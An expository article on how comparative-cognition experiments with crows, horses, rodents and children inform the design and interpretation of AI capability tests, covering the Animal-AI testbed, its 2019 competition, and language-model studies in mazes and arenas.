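# Animal Cognition Experiments as Tests of Tool Innovation and Planning in AI

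## What the animal experiments test

Comparative cognition is the experimental study of how different species learn, remember, reason and decide. Much of its evidence comes from paradigms, which are standard experimental designs, each with its own apparatus, procedure and controls, that researchers can reuse with new subjects. A puzzle built for crows may later be used with apes or four-year-old children. Since 2019, researchers have also rebuilt some of these paradigms as tests for artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

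An experiment with New Caledonian crows, which use stick tools in the wild, shows how such a design works. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018) put food in a see-through box, 15 centimetres behind a narrow slot, and gave eight crows wooden rods long enough to push it out. All eight did so in their first trial. The experimenters then replaced the rods with pieces about 8 centimetres long, some hollow (syringe barrels) and others solid and thin enough to fit inside them. No single piece reached the food, but two pieces pushed firmly together did. Four of the crows joined two pieces and got the food, each within six minutes of handling the pieces and after at most ten failed attempts. The other four kept poking at the food with pieces that were too short.

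A crow that passed may have worked out in advance, by some kind of mental simulation, what the joined pieces would do. It may instead have joined two pieces by accident, perhaps while probing the hollow one for food, found itself holding a long stick, and later repeated an action that had worked. Von Bayern and colleagues ran further tests to distinguish these explanations. They swapped the syringes for drinking straws, and all four birds still built tools. They also put the food within reach of a single short piece on half the trials, to see whether the birds joined pieces only when they had to. The crows reached first with a joined tool on 79% of trials when the food was far away and on 29% when it was near, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four birds. One bird, Mango, later made tools of three and four parts when given even shorter pieces.

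The birds had already earned food by joining pieces before all those later trials, so the trials cannot show how the crows first came to join them. The main evidence against a lucky accident is how the crows moved. They pushed the pieces together with a few steady insertions, unlike the rapid up-and-down probing of a crow looking for food, and carried the joined pieces straight to the box. Von Bayern and colleagues think that reinforcement of an accident explains this poorly, but they concede that the underlying process remains unclear.

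### Using, choosing, making and inventing tools

Researchers have never fully agreed on what counts as tool use. Hurwitz, Almeida‐Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Impacted Bones*, collect five common definitions and use a simple one, in which an animal uses a tool when it manipulates an object that is not part of its body to achieve a goal. Benjamin Beck's older definition adds that the user must hold or carry the object and orient it properly. St. Amant and Horton's definition requires only that the user control a freely movable object in order to change something else or to gain or pass on information. The choice matters for a simulated agent without hands that can push a block but cannot pick it up, because the block is not a tool on a strict reading of Beck's definition.

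Tool selection means choosing a suitable tool from ready-made objects. Tool manufacture means changing or combining objects so that they will do the job, though psychologists who work with children often use the term only when the child has first watched a demonstration. Tool innovation means making a tool, or finding a new use for an object, without being taught or trained to do so. All three rely on affordances, the actions that an object's shape or material makes possible, such as prying with a key.

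Children can be better at choosing a tool than at inventing or using one. In one well-known task, a child must lift a small basket by its handle out of a tall tube using only a straight, bendable wire. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* (Laumer, Call and colleagues, 2018) recounts that most four-year-olds who could choose between a hooked wire and a straight one took the hook. But only around 5% of children under five, and about half of eight-year-olds, thought of bending the straight wire themselves. Almost all of them could do it once somebody had shown them how. *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge* describes an experiment in which three-year-olds were better at picking the right ready-made tool than at using it to get a toy out of a box. San children in southern Africa, who have few shop-bought toys, are also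 poor innovators according to *Imitation by combination*, and so are adults when the task is complex enough.

An AI system that picks the right object from a list has therefore passed the test that four-year-olds pass, which is little evidence that it could have invented the tool. Whether making a tool counts as innovation also depends on what the subject did before. Laumer and colleagues count a tool as innovative only if making it lies outside the animal's habitual repertoire. The crow Betty became famous for bending wire into a hook, but researchers later saw wild crows bend their tools with the same movements, which made it harder to tell whether her hook met that standard. For an AI system, the equivalent of that repertoire is whatever it encountered in training.

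### Planning, hidden objects and waiting

Planning is choosing an action now because of its predicted consequences several steps or some time later. In a classic test, the subject must use one tool to fetch another, and only the second tool can reach the food. A subject that can see everything at once can solve this without planning, because the result of each step can prompt the next. Psychologists call this chaining. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) therefore hid each stage from the others behind wooden screens and added a decoy tool that was no use. The crows had to remember where things were when choosing their first step.

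Object permanence is behaving as though an object still exists and has a location when it can't be perceived. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget tested it by covering a toy with a cloth and watching whether an infant searched for the toy. In later versions, the experimenter moves the object behind one of several screens.

Delayed gratification means giving up a smaller reward now for a larger one later. The experimenter puts a smaller treat within reach and gives a larger one only if the subject waits. To pass for the right reason, the subject must want the larger reward, expect it to come and resist taking the smaller one.

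### Ruling out the simpler explanation

In all of these designs, the task has to separate the ability of interest from simpler ways of getting the same result. Researchers most often suspect associative learning, which means learning links between stimuli, actions and rewards from experience, without simulating future events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes two familiar forms. In classical conditioning, an animal links one stimulus with another, as when Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a sound that had regularly preceded food. In operant conditioning, an animal links its own actions with what follows them. For example, a cat in a puzzle box does many things, one of which happens to open the door. Over many trials, the cat does that one sooner and the others less, until it can look to an observer as though it understands the latch.

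Kozzy Voudouris, writing about the evaluation of AI, discusses a cat of this kind that George Romanes described in 1892. The cat would jump at a door, hang from the handle by one paw, press the latch with the other and push off from the doorpost with her hind legs. If she understood the mechanism, she could probably open a slightly different door. If she was copying people, she would need to see someone open it first. If she had learned by trial and error, a new latch would probably defeat her. If she had tied the trick to an irrelevant cue, such as the colour of the door, repainting it might defeat her too. Watching her open the same door again would not distinguish between these explanations, so the experimenter has to change the door.

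Clever Hans is the standard warning about skipping this step. In the early 1900s, this Berlin horse seemed to do arithmetic, tell the time and recognise playing cards, tapping out his answers with a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was apparently sincere, and a first official inquiry in 1904 found the abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans with questioners who knew the answer and questioners who did not. He reported in *Clever Hans* (1911) that the horse was right in 90 to 100% of the trials in each series when the questioner knew the answer, but in at most 10% when the questioner did not, which Pfungst attributed to chance.

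Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had been far less clear, because Hans strained to look around them and the observers often could not tell whether he had succeeded. He got 72% of those doubtful tests right. Von Osten had counted such cases as tests without sight, and anyone who did the same would have concluded that the horse needed no visual signal.

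The signal was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unintentionally jerked their heads up a tiny amount, and he stopped. Pfungst could get any answer he wanted by making these movements on purpose.

Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, argues that nobody who knows the right answer should both pose the question and score the animal's response. One person can set up the trial, and another who doesn't know the right answer can record what the animal does. A screen or a computer can also keep the experimenter out of sight. Beran wrote the paper because he kept receiving manuscripts that ignored this precaution. The problem also arises outside the laboratory. In one study he cites, handlers of drug- and explosive-sniffing dogs reported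 more alerts at places where they wrongly believed drugs or explosives were hidden.

Conwy Lloyd Morgan, one of the founders of the field, gave this caution its best-known form in the 1890s. Morgan's canon holds that when more than one explanation of an animal's behaviour is plausible, psychologists should favour the one that appeals to the "lower" mental faculty. Many philosophers now reject it as a general rule. It is often unclear which faculties count as lower. The rule also guards against only one kind of mistake. Researchers who always follow it will sometimes deny an animal an ability it has, an error that the primatologist Frans de Waal named "anthropodenial". Irina Mikhalevich, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, adds that the practice can reinforce itself. If researchers choose associative learning whenever two explanations are equally plausible, it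 will seem more widespread among animals than it is, and they can then cite its apparent prevalence as a reason to choose it again.

On one reading, Morgan based his canon on evolution, reasoning that higher faculties evolve out of lower ones and so should be rarer. That reasoning does not apply to machines, which have no such ancestry. The reason to suspect a simpler explanation for an AI system's behavior has to come from elsewhere, and it can usually come from what is known about the system's training.

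### From animals to machines

The two kinds of AI system that matter most here are reinforcement learning agents and language model agents. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error to choose actions that increase a numerical reward. A learning rule makes it more likely to repeat actions that led to reward in similar situations. The method grew partly out of research on animal learning. Because such an agent resembles the cat in the puzzle box, associative learning is the first explanation to consider when it passes a test. Associative learning is not the only possible explanation, because some programs also search through simulated future moves before they act. A language model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. A language model agent is a language model that repeatedly receives observations and outputs actions, such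 as "turn left" or "pick up the stick". The interface is everything between the model and the task, including how observations are shown, which actions are allowed, what is remembered and what the prompt says.

Unlike a crow, a language model may pass a test because it has read about the experiment. Voudouris gives the example of a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Several earlier models correctly inferred that somebody who had seen only the label would expect chocolate. They wrongly gave the same answer when the bag was transparent and the popcorn visible, so memory of similar stories explains their first success at least as well as an understanding of other people's beliefs does.

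Interpreting failures takes as much care as interpreting successes. Psychologists distinguish competence, the ability itself, from performance, what a subject does in a particular test. Piaget concluded from his cloth experiment that infants younger than about nine months do not understand that hidden objects still exist. Many of his successors disagree because a young infant may know that the toy is there but forget to look for it, or lack the coordination to get it out, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

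Mitchell's own group found the same gap in machines. They gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models visual puzzles in which the solver must discover a rule that turns one coloured grid into another. When the puzzles were shown as images, the models sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it because they had misjudged the size of the grid. When the grids were given as text, the models sometimes did the opposite. In about 30% of the cases where a model produced the correct grid, the rule it stated was wrong or was not the one the puzzle's designer had in mind. Scoring only the final grids would therefore have understated the models' grasp of the rules with images and overstated it with text. Mitchell describes this problem using a term from psychology, construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

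AI researchers had practical reasons for turning to animal experiments. The designs need no language, so they suit a reinforcement learning agent that has never processed a word. They also include controls, developed through long debate, for simple strategies that can pass for understanding. And they test abilities rather than single tasks. A program that plays chess superbly may be unable to do anything else, but a researcher testing object permanence can change the screens, the object and the route to it, and see whether the subject still succeeds. Murray Shanahan and colleagues, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe animal cognition as "a compendium of well understood, nonlinguistic, intelligent behaviour". The Animal-AI testbed of 2019 put 300 tasks of this sort into one simulated arena. "Well understood" is an overstatement, however, because much about the crows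 remains unexplained. Von Bayern and colleagues said the next challenge was to build explicit models, in software or in physical machines, that could match what their birds had done.

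## Rebuilding an animal experiment for an artificial agent

A crow comes to an experiment hungry, able to see and walk, and already knowing that solid objects will block its way. A new reinforcement learning agent has none of this, so researchers who rebuild the experiment must find a substitute for each. One example is the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated laboratory that researchers in London, Cambridge and Valencia released in 2019. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) describe its first version in *The Animal-AI Environment*.

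### Hunger and the apparatus

Experimenters often withhold food from an animal before a test so that it will work for a treat. In Animal-AI, a running score provides the incentive instead. Coloured balls represent food, and an agent that touches one gains points equal to the ball's diameter, which ranges from 1 to 5 units. Each attempt at a task, or episode, has a fixed number of time steps, T, and the agent loses 1/T points at every step. An agent that finds no food therefore ends with −1, and one that takes longer to reach the food ends with a lower score.

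Hunger motivates an animal from birth, but an agent must be trained before its score affects what it does. The easiest tests in Animal-AI therefore check whether the agent will fetch food in plain view, which an experimenter would not need to check in a dog. The time penalty also hides differences that a laboratory observer would notice. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) point out in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* that a slow, careful agent on the right track can get the same low score as one that rushes about almost at random. In tests of waiting, the penalty lowers the agent's score for every moment it waits.

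The apparatus becomes a fenced arena of 40 by 40 units. The agent is a ball one unit across that can move forwards or backwards and turn six degrees at a time. It receives the image from a single forward-facing camera and its own speed. Walls, ramps and tunnels are fixed, and some of the walls and tunnels are transparent. Boxes and L- or U-shaped blocks move when the agent pushes them. Green food ends the episode, while gold food lets it continue as long as there is more to collect.

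Red balls subtract their diameter from the score and end the episode. Red floor subtracts 1 point and also ends the episode, much as a pit or trap would end an animal's trial. Orange floor, which replaces the electrified floors of some animal experiments, makes the time penalty ten times as large. To hide something temporarily, the experimenter "turns off the lights", which replaces the camera image with a black one.

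A ball without hands can't pull anything towards itself, which changes some tasks a great deal. Human babies can pull in an out-of-reach object with a string at about 42 weeks. In the Animal-AI version, the player has to drag food out of a red zone with a large block, either by turning away from the food and pushing one end of the block or by reversing into it. Voudouris and colleagues gave children aged 6 to 10 two tasks of this kind, and the children did badly on both. An agent that fails these tasks may have trouble with the controls or the view rather than with cause and effect.

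Experimenters who work with animals often close a door or remove the other option once the subject has chosen. In Animal-AI, no one can step in during a test, so everything has to follow from the starting layout, the physics and the agent's own movements. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes forcing a choice by starting the agent on a raised blue platform that it could roll off but not climb back onto.

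### Training and the unseen test

A laboratory animal gets time to become used to the box, the room and the food before the experiment begins. An Animal-AI agent has to learn far more at this stage, including what a wall is, so training replaces both upbringing and familiarisation. Beyret and colleagues supplied a practice arena with every type of object and let developers train their agents on any arrangement they liked. If one agent then beats another, nobody can tell from the scores whether it has a better learning algorithm or had better practice.

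Beyret and colleagues used mazes to illustrate the effect of practice. They trained two agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when it has led to more reward than expected, but limits how far each update can go. One agent trained on two-by-two mazes, and the other trained among randomly placed walls, without any mazes. The first agent then solved 99% of two-by-two mazes, 78% of three-by-three mazes, 55% of irregular mazes and 41% of circular mazes. The second solved 64%, 70%, 53% and 39% of the same types. Beyret and colleagues stress how much the first agent's success rate fell as the mazes became less familiar. It still did better than the second agent on every type, though by only two percentage points on irregular and circular mazes, so the more varied training reduced the drop but did not produce a better navigator.

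Animal researchers usually care most about a subject's first trial with a new apparatus, because a subject that has practised may simply repeat what worked. AI researchers more often test a program on new examples of the kind it trained on. The Animal-AI team followed the animal researchers by using only objects that an agent could have met in training, but in layouts that its developers had never seen. Each test can work this way only once, because developers can train their agents for it as soon as it is public.

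The resulting testbed has ten levels of 30 tests, and each test has three variants that differ in details such as the starting position, which makes 900 tasks. In level 1 the agent has to fetch food, and in level 2 it has to choose the better of several rewards. Level 3 adds obstacles and level 4 adds penalty areas. In level 5 the agent has to work out where food must be by elimination, or how to reach food that rests on another object. Level 6 repeats earlier tests with new colours and shapes, and level 7 repeats them with the lights going off. In level 8 food moves out of sight. In level 9 the agent has to choose between different quantities, and in level 10 it can get the food only by moving another object. The pass mark for each task generally requires the agent to collect as much food as is possible in the time allowed. The variants help to show whether a pass was luck, since an agent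 that passes one and fails the other two probably lacks the ability being tested.

### The 2019 competition

The Animal-AI Olympics opened these tests to outside developers. Sixty teams spent four months training agents and submitted 61. The teams knew the arena, the objects and the general themes of the tests, but not the layouts. A team that sent an agent to the private test server learned only how many tests the agent had passed.

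Most entries used reinforcement learning with neural networks. Denys Makoviichuk, who won with an agent named Trrrrr, used PPO and a network with a memory for recent events. According to Crosby and colleagues, he built practice arenas by hand, trained the agent, watched what it did on tests of his own, changed the arenas, the algorithm or the rewards, and then repeated the process. For example, he added a small reward for moving upwards so that the agent would seek out ramps.

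The organisers also hand-coded a very simple agent for comparison. It adds up the colours in the left and right halves of its view and moves towards food and away from penalties. The table gives the percentage of tests passed by this agent, by the best entry for each type of task, and on average by the entries that beat this agent overall.

| Type of task | Hand-coded agent | Best entry | Average of better entries |
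|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 56.7 | 75.6 | 61.0 |
| Y-shaped mazes (choosing a reward) | 72.5 | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| Detours | 0.0 | 31.1 | 17.5 |
| Radial mazes | 7.4 | 51.9 | 30.5 |
| Finding food by elimination | 0.0 | 25.9 | 14.3 |
| Delayed gratification | 32.1 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 44.4 | 30.6 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Numerosity (choosing by quantity) | 41.1 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
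| Tool use | 0.8 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| New colours and shapes | 26.7 | 54.4 | 35.0 |
| Lights going off | 28.9 | 57.8 | 40.5 |

In the first column, a rule that only compares patches of colour passes 41% of the numerosity tests, about as many as the average of the better entries, so a score of 50% shouldn't be read as half an ability to judge number. An agent that always heads for visible food can't pass the detour or object permanence tests, which explains the zeros in that column, so even a score of 25% on those tests needs some other explanation.

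An artificial agent can't be assumed to have even basic motivation to get food. The results page of the Animal-AI Olympics lists only 29 entries that passed all nine tests in which food lay straight ahead. On harder tests, the ten best teams averaged 9% at level 8 and 2% at level 10.

### Agents and children on the same tasks

Beyret and colleagues wrote that people pass close to 100% of the tests. Voudouris and colleagues thought this needed checking, because researchers often overestimate how well humans do on tasks designed for animals, a mistake the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". The team picked four tasks at random from each level, turned them into an online game and recruited children aged 6 to 10. The children watched a two-minute video, practised in tutorial arenas and had twice as long as the agents for each task, to allow for slower human reactions. Fifty-nine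 children finished all 40 tasks. The team then excluded every child and agent that had not passed at least two of the four food-fetching tasks, which left 52 children and 30 of the agents from 2019.

On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents earned 34%. At least six children solved each task, so every task was possible. The best agent, Trrrrr, and the runner-up, ironbar, both scored at about the 22nd percentile of the children.

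Agents and children did about equally well at levels 1 and 2, but children did significantly better at each of the other eight. The gap was widest at level 3, where a randomly chosen agent would have outscored a randomly chosen child only about 3% of the time. The figure was 5% at level 8, where food goes out of sight, and 10% at level 6, where colours and shapes change. It was 25% at level 10, mainly because the children also did badly there.

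The agents and the children mostly made different mistakes. The children's scores fell steadily as the levels rose, while the agents as a group showed no reliable trend, although the two best, Trrrrr and ironbar, did. When food lay behind a transparent barrier, both of these agents drove into it and kept pushing. The agents also did far worse at reaching food in an oddly coloured arena than in an ordinary one. Trrrrr could get round a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y, but not when the agent started there. Of two tasks that required waiting, ironbar passed the ordinary one and failed the one in which the lights went off, and Trrrrr did the reverse. This suggests that neither had a general ability to wait.

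Voudouris and colleagues also ran a program that sorted all 82 players into two groups using only their scores, with no labels for children or agents. One group contained most of the children and the agent ironbar, and the other contained the remaining ten children and all the other agents. A second method separated children from agents more cleanly and placed ironbar with the agents.

Some of these differences come from the game itself. The two best agents beat the average child on some tasks with the lights off, but they received their speed as numbers, whereas the children had to read it from a display while they played. Age made no clear difference to the children's scores, but experience with joystick-controlled video games seemed to help. No researcher was present, so parents or older siblings may have helped the children. Because the developers had not disclosed how they trained their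 agents, the result applies to those 30 agents and not to reinforcement learning in general.

### Controls and later versions

The score an agent would get by chance is hard to calculate over hundreds of steps in an arena with ramps and rolling food, so researchers run an agent that acts at random and use its score as the chance level. A hand-coded agent shows how well a simple rule performs. If a trained agent does no better than the hand-coded one, its score is no evidence of anything more sophisticated than the rule.

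In *The Animal-AI Environment* (*Behavior Research Methods*, 2025), Voudouris, Slater and colleagues ran both controls alongside two trained agents. One agent used PPO and the other used Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict the results of its actions. In the first experiment, the agent had to collect ten pieces of fruit that dropped from a tree. After a million training steps, Dreamer-v3 did very well, but not significantly better than a rule for moving towards food.

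In the second experiment, the agent had to press a button to release the food. PPO learned nothing useful from practising the full task. The researchers then trained another PPO agent in stages, starting it right in front of the button and then gradually further away. This agent solved some versions, but its scores were not reliably better than chance. Dreamer-v3 learned the task with or without the stages, but did better with them.

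Dreamer-v3 and PPO were then tested on the whole testbed, which was no longer secret. Both had trained for 25 million steps on one of the three variants of every test, so they had already practised a third of what they were tested on. Even so, Dreamer-v3 would have come only 25th among 64 agents in the 2019 ranking, with the hand-coded agent 27th, the random agent 60th and PPO 61st. Trrrrr had won the competition with a customised version of PPO, trained for 70 million steps in arenas that Makoviichuk designed himself. PPO's result on this testbed can therefore range from first place to below the random agent, depending on how someone adapts and trains it.

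Voudouris and colleagues conclude that the testbed is still hard for the best reinforcement learning agents. Trrrrr and ironbar stayed ahead of everything else the team tried, but the team tried only two new agents and says that more training or better practice might raise the scores. The results from 2019 to 2022 are best read as a record of what a few dozen early entries could do. Researchers have since also used the arena to test language models that accept images.

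The 2025 version also restores some of what the first one lost. Researchers can now hold the agent still at the start of an episode while everything else moves, so it can watch where the food goes before it acts, as an animal behind a barrier would. The time penalty does not begin until they release the agent. The 2025 version also has food dispensers, signs with symbols, and rewards that gain or lose value over time.

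In *Articulated Animal AI*, Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024) replaced the agent's body with one that has four legs and eight joints, so the agent must learn to walk before it can fetch anything. They added an easier level for learning to walk and another that tests movement over rough ground. They also replaced the red floor with real holes, and their program generates each test at random, at a difficulty from 0 to 10. A built-in training scheme favours tasks on which the agent's recent rewards vary most relative to their average, because the agent is probably learning or forgetting something on those tasks. Legs make the simulation more like an animal, but they also add a way to fail that has nothing to do with reasoning. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz report no scores, so how much this matters in practice is unknown.

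### Do trained agents choose the larger amount?

In *Discerning Quantity*, Donnelly and Keedwell (2026) studied the skill behind level 9 separately. Their two subjects were PPO and A-Learning, a model of associative learning. Earlier simulations had predicted that A-Learning would come to prefer larger amounts of food, but in those simulations it picked from a short list of ready-made actions, such as taking the dish with more food. Donnelly and Keedwell wanted to know whether it would still choose well if it had to find its own way to the food.

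A-Learning stores a value, v, for each pairing of something it detects, s, with something it can do, b. After each action it adjusts that value:

Δv(s→b) = α [u(s′) + w(s′) − v(s→b)]

Here s′ is what the agent detects next, u is the built-in value of s′, w is the value s′ has acquired through experience, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The rule strengthens a movement that led to food without comparing that food with the food the agent passed up.

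Each episode began with the agent on top of a barrier between two pits, only one of which it could enter. It sensed the type and distance of objects along nine rays that fanned out ahead of it. In the first experiment, one pit held one piece of food and the other held two. In the second, the pits held two and three pieces. Each piece was worth 2 points. Every agent went through ten runs of 1,000 episodes. A-Learning and one version of PPO began with no training. Other PPO agents had first trained for 10,000 steps to reach a single piece of food, either in a tunnel or in an open field.

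Swapping the contents of the pits showed that the best trained PPO agents each tended to veer to one side, and so appeared to judge number well when the larger amount was there. The best tunnel-trained agent averaged 0.88 points when the larger amount was on the right and 2.26 when it was on the left. The best field-trained agent's average fell from 1.30 to −0.11 with the same swap. The untrained PPO agent found hardly any food.

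A-Learning had no such preference for one side. At its best setting, it learned to collect both pieces in eight runs out of ten. At other settings, it tended to repeat whichever route had first led it to food, even if that route led to only one piece. Donnelly and Keedwell then placed one piece at random in each episode, so no memorised route would always work. After this change, the previously best setting performed worst. Giving the agent 15 rays, enough to detect all five pieces at once in the second experiment, did not improve its choices, although better eyesight should help a subject that compares quantities.

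The hand-coded agent, using the same nine rays as the trained agents, took the larger amount in every episode of the first two experiments. The rays therefore carried enough information, and the trained agents must have failed because of how they had learned to use it. It is less clear how far this counts against PPO, because its practice arenas contained only one piece of food at a time, which gave it no chance to learn that more was better, and it trained for only 10,000 steps, compared with 70 million for Trrrrr. Donnelly and Keedwell recommend more varied training rather than longer training, which they argue would only have strengthened the agents' habits. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

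## Language models in mazes and arenas built for animals

The agents of 2019 had to learn the Animal-AI arena from scratch. A language model can attempt the same arena without practice because it can read a description of it and has already learned from text that walls block the way and balls roll. The experimenter has less to teach, but must decide how to present the arena in words or pictures, how to turn the model's written output into movement, and how to give it a memory of earlier steps, and these decisions can change a score as much as the choice of model does.

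### Three models in the Animal-AI arena

In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) connected Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to the arena. They used the 40 tasks that Voudouris and colleagues had given to children, four from each of the ten levels. Each model tried every task three times, for a total of 12 trials per model at each level.

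The models acted by writing short scripts built from three commands. Go moves the agent forwards or backwards by a chosen number of steps, and Turn rotates it by a chosen number of degrees. Think has no effect in the arena, but lets the model describe what it sees and plan its next move. The model received a single picture after each script finished, and none while it was running. With the picture came the current score and a record of the model's observations and actions so far in that episode. The model could send at most 30 scripts per episode.

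These commands were a compromise between asking a model for a decision at every time step, which would have cost too much, and letting it call ready-made functions, which might have spared it some of the reasoning that the tasks were meant to test.

The researchers also told the models far more than an experimenter can tell a crow. They wrote in the prompt that green and yellow balls were rewards and that red floor was deadly. They also explained that transparent walls block the way, that grey blocks move if the agent runs into them hard enough, and that the lights might go out. A model could therefore apply rules that an animal would have to discover.

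All three models passed some tasks at level 1, where the agent fetches food, and at level 2, where it chooses the better reward. They passed a few at levels 5, 6 and 8. They did not beat the ten best agents from 2019 at any level. At levels 3, 8, 9 and 10 they did about as well as those agents, but both groups passed so rarely that a difference would have been hard to detect.

The children did better than the models at every level. Some of the models' scores fell within the middle half of the children's scores, but only at levels 4, 5, 9 and 10, and those scores were very low. The children had an advantage because they played all 40 tasks in a row and could learn as they went, while a model began each task with no record of the others.

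To imitate the children's introductory video, Mecattaf and colleagues gave the models a worked example that paired pictures from a practice level with the script an expert would write in response to each. The expert tried out the controls, hurried across orange floor, avoided red balls, pushed through a pile of boxes and collected the food. The many pictures made each trial expensive, so the team tested the example only at levels 1 to 3.

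The example made no consistent difference. GPT-4o improved at levels 2 and 3, and its level 3 score reached the lower end of the children's range. Gemini got worse at both levels. Claude got slightly worse at level 1, improved at level 2 and stayed the same at level 3. One extra pass in 12 trials raises a score by eight percentage points, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

### When steering problems look like reasoning problems

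Mecattaf and colleagues often saw a model line up almost correctly with the food and narrowly miss it. The model could then end up past the food and need more scripts to turn around and try again.

The instructions probably made this worse. The models had to centre the food in view before moving, but could never turn by less than 25 degrees. A model whose food lay 12 degrees to one side could follow both rules only by turning too far and then turning back. If it moved straight ahead instead and the food was 15 units away, it would pass 3.1 units from the food's centre, just missing even the largest ball, which is five units across. The models also had to put turns and moves in separate scripts, so each correction used some of the allowance of 30.

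Models can also fail because they receive only one picture per script. A model that turns 180 degrees sees what was behind it but misses food that lay 90 degrees to its right. At level 8, where food goes out of sight, the food may roll behind a wall while a script is running, leaving the model with no picture of where it went. If the model then searches in the wrong place, it gets the same score as a subject that does not understand that hidden objects still exist.

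Children and trained agents could act at every time step, so they did not face these problems. Mecattaf and colleagues accept that steering may be harder than reasoning on some tasks. They suggest letting a model act frame by frame, or first training it on simple navigation. A hand-coded program restricted to the same commands and pictures would be another useful control, because it would show how many of the 40 tasks the interface alone makes impossible.

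The study is good evidence that three models from mid-2024, with these controls, did worse than children aged 6 to 10. It is much weaker evidence about any particular ability, because the tasks that test memory or tool use also require the most steering. It provides little evidence about current models, which are several generations newer.

### Nine rodent experiments drawn as text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) avoided much of the steering problem by turning nine rodent experiments into grids of text characters. The model usually sees a map from above, with an arrow marking its position and direction. It can move forward, rotate left or right, or stay where it is. Each reply can contain up to eight actions and a note of up to 500 characters for its own later use. The model also sees its last five exchanges with the program.

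Bugaud's prompt describes a behavioural experiment in which the model should earn as much reward as it can, and gives general advice, such as repeating actions that earned reward. It does not specify the goal, so the model has to learn that and everything else by trial and error, as a rat does. The model still has an advantage over a rat, because its training data probably included descriptions of Skinner boxes and water mazes.

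| Experiment | What the subject has to do | Rodent reference |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Find an escape platform by using landmarks | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Find the escape hole among decoys | 80% |
| Star maze | Take the correct corridor to the goal | 80% |
| T-maze | Choose the arm that holds the reward | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Empty the four baited arms out of eight without re-entering any | 70% |
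| Delayed non-match to sample | After a delay, choose the option that differs from the one shown earlier | 80% |
| Operant chamber | Press the correct lever | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Cross to the other compartment when a signal comes, before the punishment | 70% |
| Place preference | Spend more time in the chamber where rewards came | 75% |

Bugaud tested 13 models, of which seven were proprietary and six were open-weight (anyone can download them). Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, at 86.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex both scored 82.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.1%. All four scored above the average rodent reference of 78.9%. The best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 68.0%, and larger models in the same family did no better. An agent that acted at random averaged 38.0%.

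The radial arm maze separated the models most sharply. The subject has to keep track, over 20 or more steps, of which arms it has visited. The best open-weight model succeeded in 10% of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 90% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 100%. All of them had the same short record of past moves and the same space for notes, so the interface alone can't explain the weaker models' failures. GPT-4.1 scored 0%, but it mostly chose to stay where it was, so its score is weak evidence about its memory.

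The ranking was reversed in the shuttle box, where a signal warns that a punishment is coming and the subject has to cross to the other side in time. The open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-32B succeeded in 95% of trials. Most proprietary models succeeded in 10% to 40%, and the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 60%. Bugaud also ran a simple reinforcement learning program that stores a value for each action in each situation. It scored 100% in the shuttle box and 98% in the operant chamber, but 0% in the mazes.

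The shuttle box therefore needs little more than associative learning, and a model that can solve the radial arm maze can probably learn what the signal means. Bugaud suggests, but has not tested, that the stronger models are more cautious about acting early, when the rewards are still hard to interpret, and that the 50 steps run out before they have learned enough. If so, the low scores reflect what these models tend to do at the start of a task more than what they can learn.

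### Did a language model outperform a rat?

Bugaud estimated CheeseBench's rodent figures from published studies of each experiment and tested no rats or mice on the benchmark itself. Most of the studies measured something other than success or failure, such as how far an animal swam or how many wrong holes it tried. He therefore chose a pass mark for the text version and estimated from the published learning curves how many trials would meet it by the end of training. The animals trained for 4 to 30 sessions, while the models had a single run. The shuttle box figure of 70% comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, and sedentary rats in the same study reached about 53%. Bugaud calls the figures order-of-magnitude reference points, so a difference of eight percentage points between a model's score and one of them means very little.

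The models' averages are also inflated because Bugaud counted only the display mode in which a model did best on each experiment. Each model attempted every experiment in three modes: a map from above, a cropped view centred on the agent, and an imitation of a three-dimensional view. Using only the map lowers the averages by about 5 to 15 percentage points. That would put Claude Opus 4.7 somewhere between 72% and 82%, a range that includes the rodent reference.

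Counting only the best of three modes lets chance inflate a model's score, especially when there are few trials. The proprietary models had ten trials in each mode, and the open-weight models typically had fifty. If a model had an even chance of passing any trial, whatever the mode, its best score would average about 63% with ten trials per mode but about 56% with fifty. The method therefore slightly favours the proprietary models. This can't explain the 90-point gap in the radial arm maze, but it could account for part of the gap between the overall averages.

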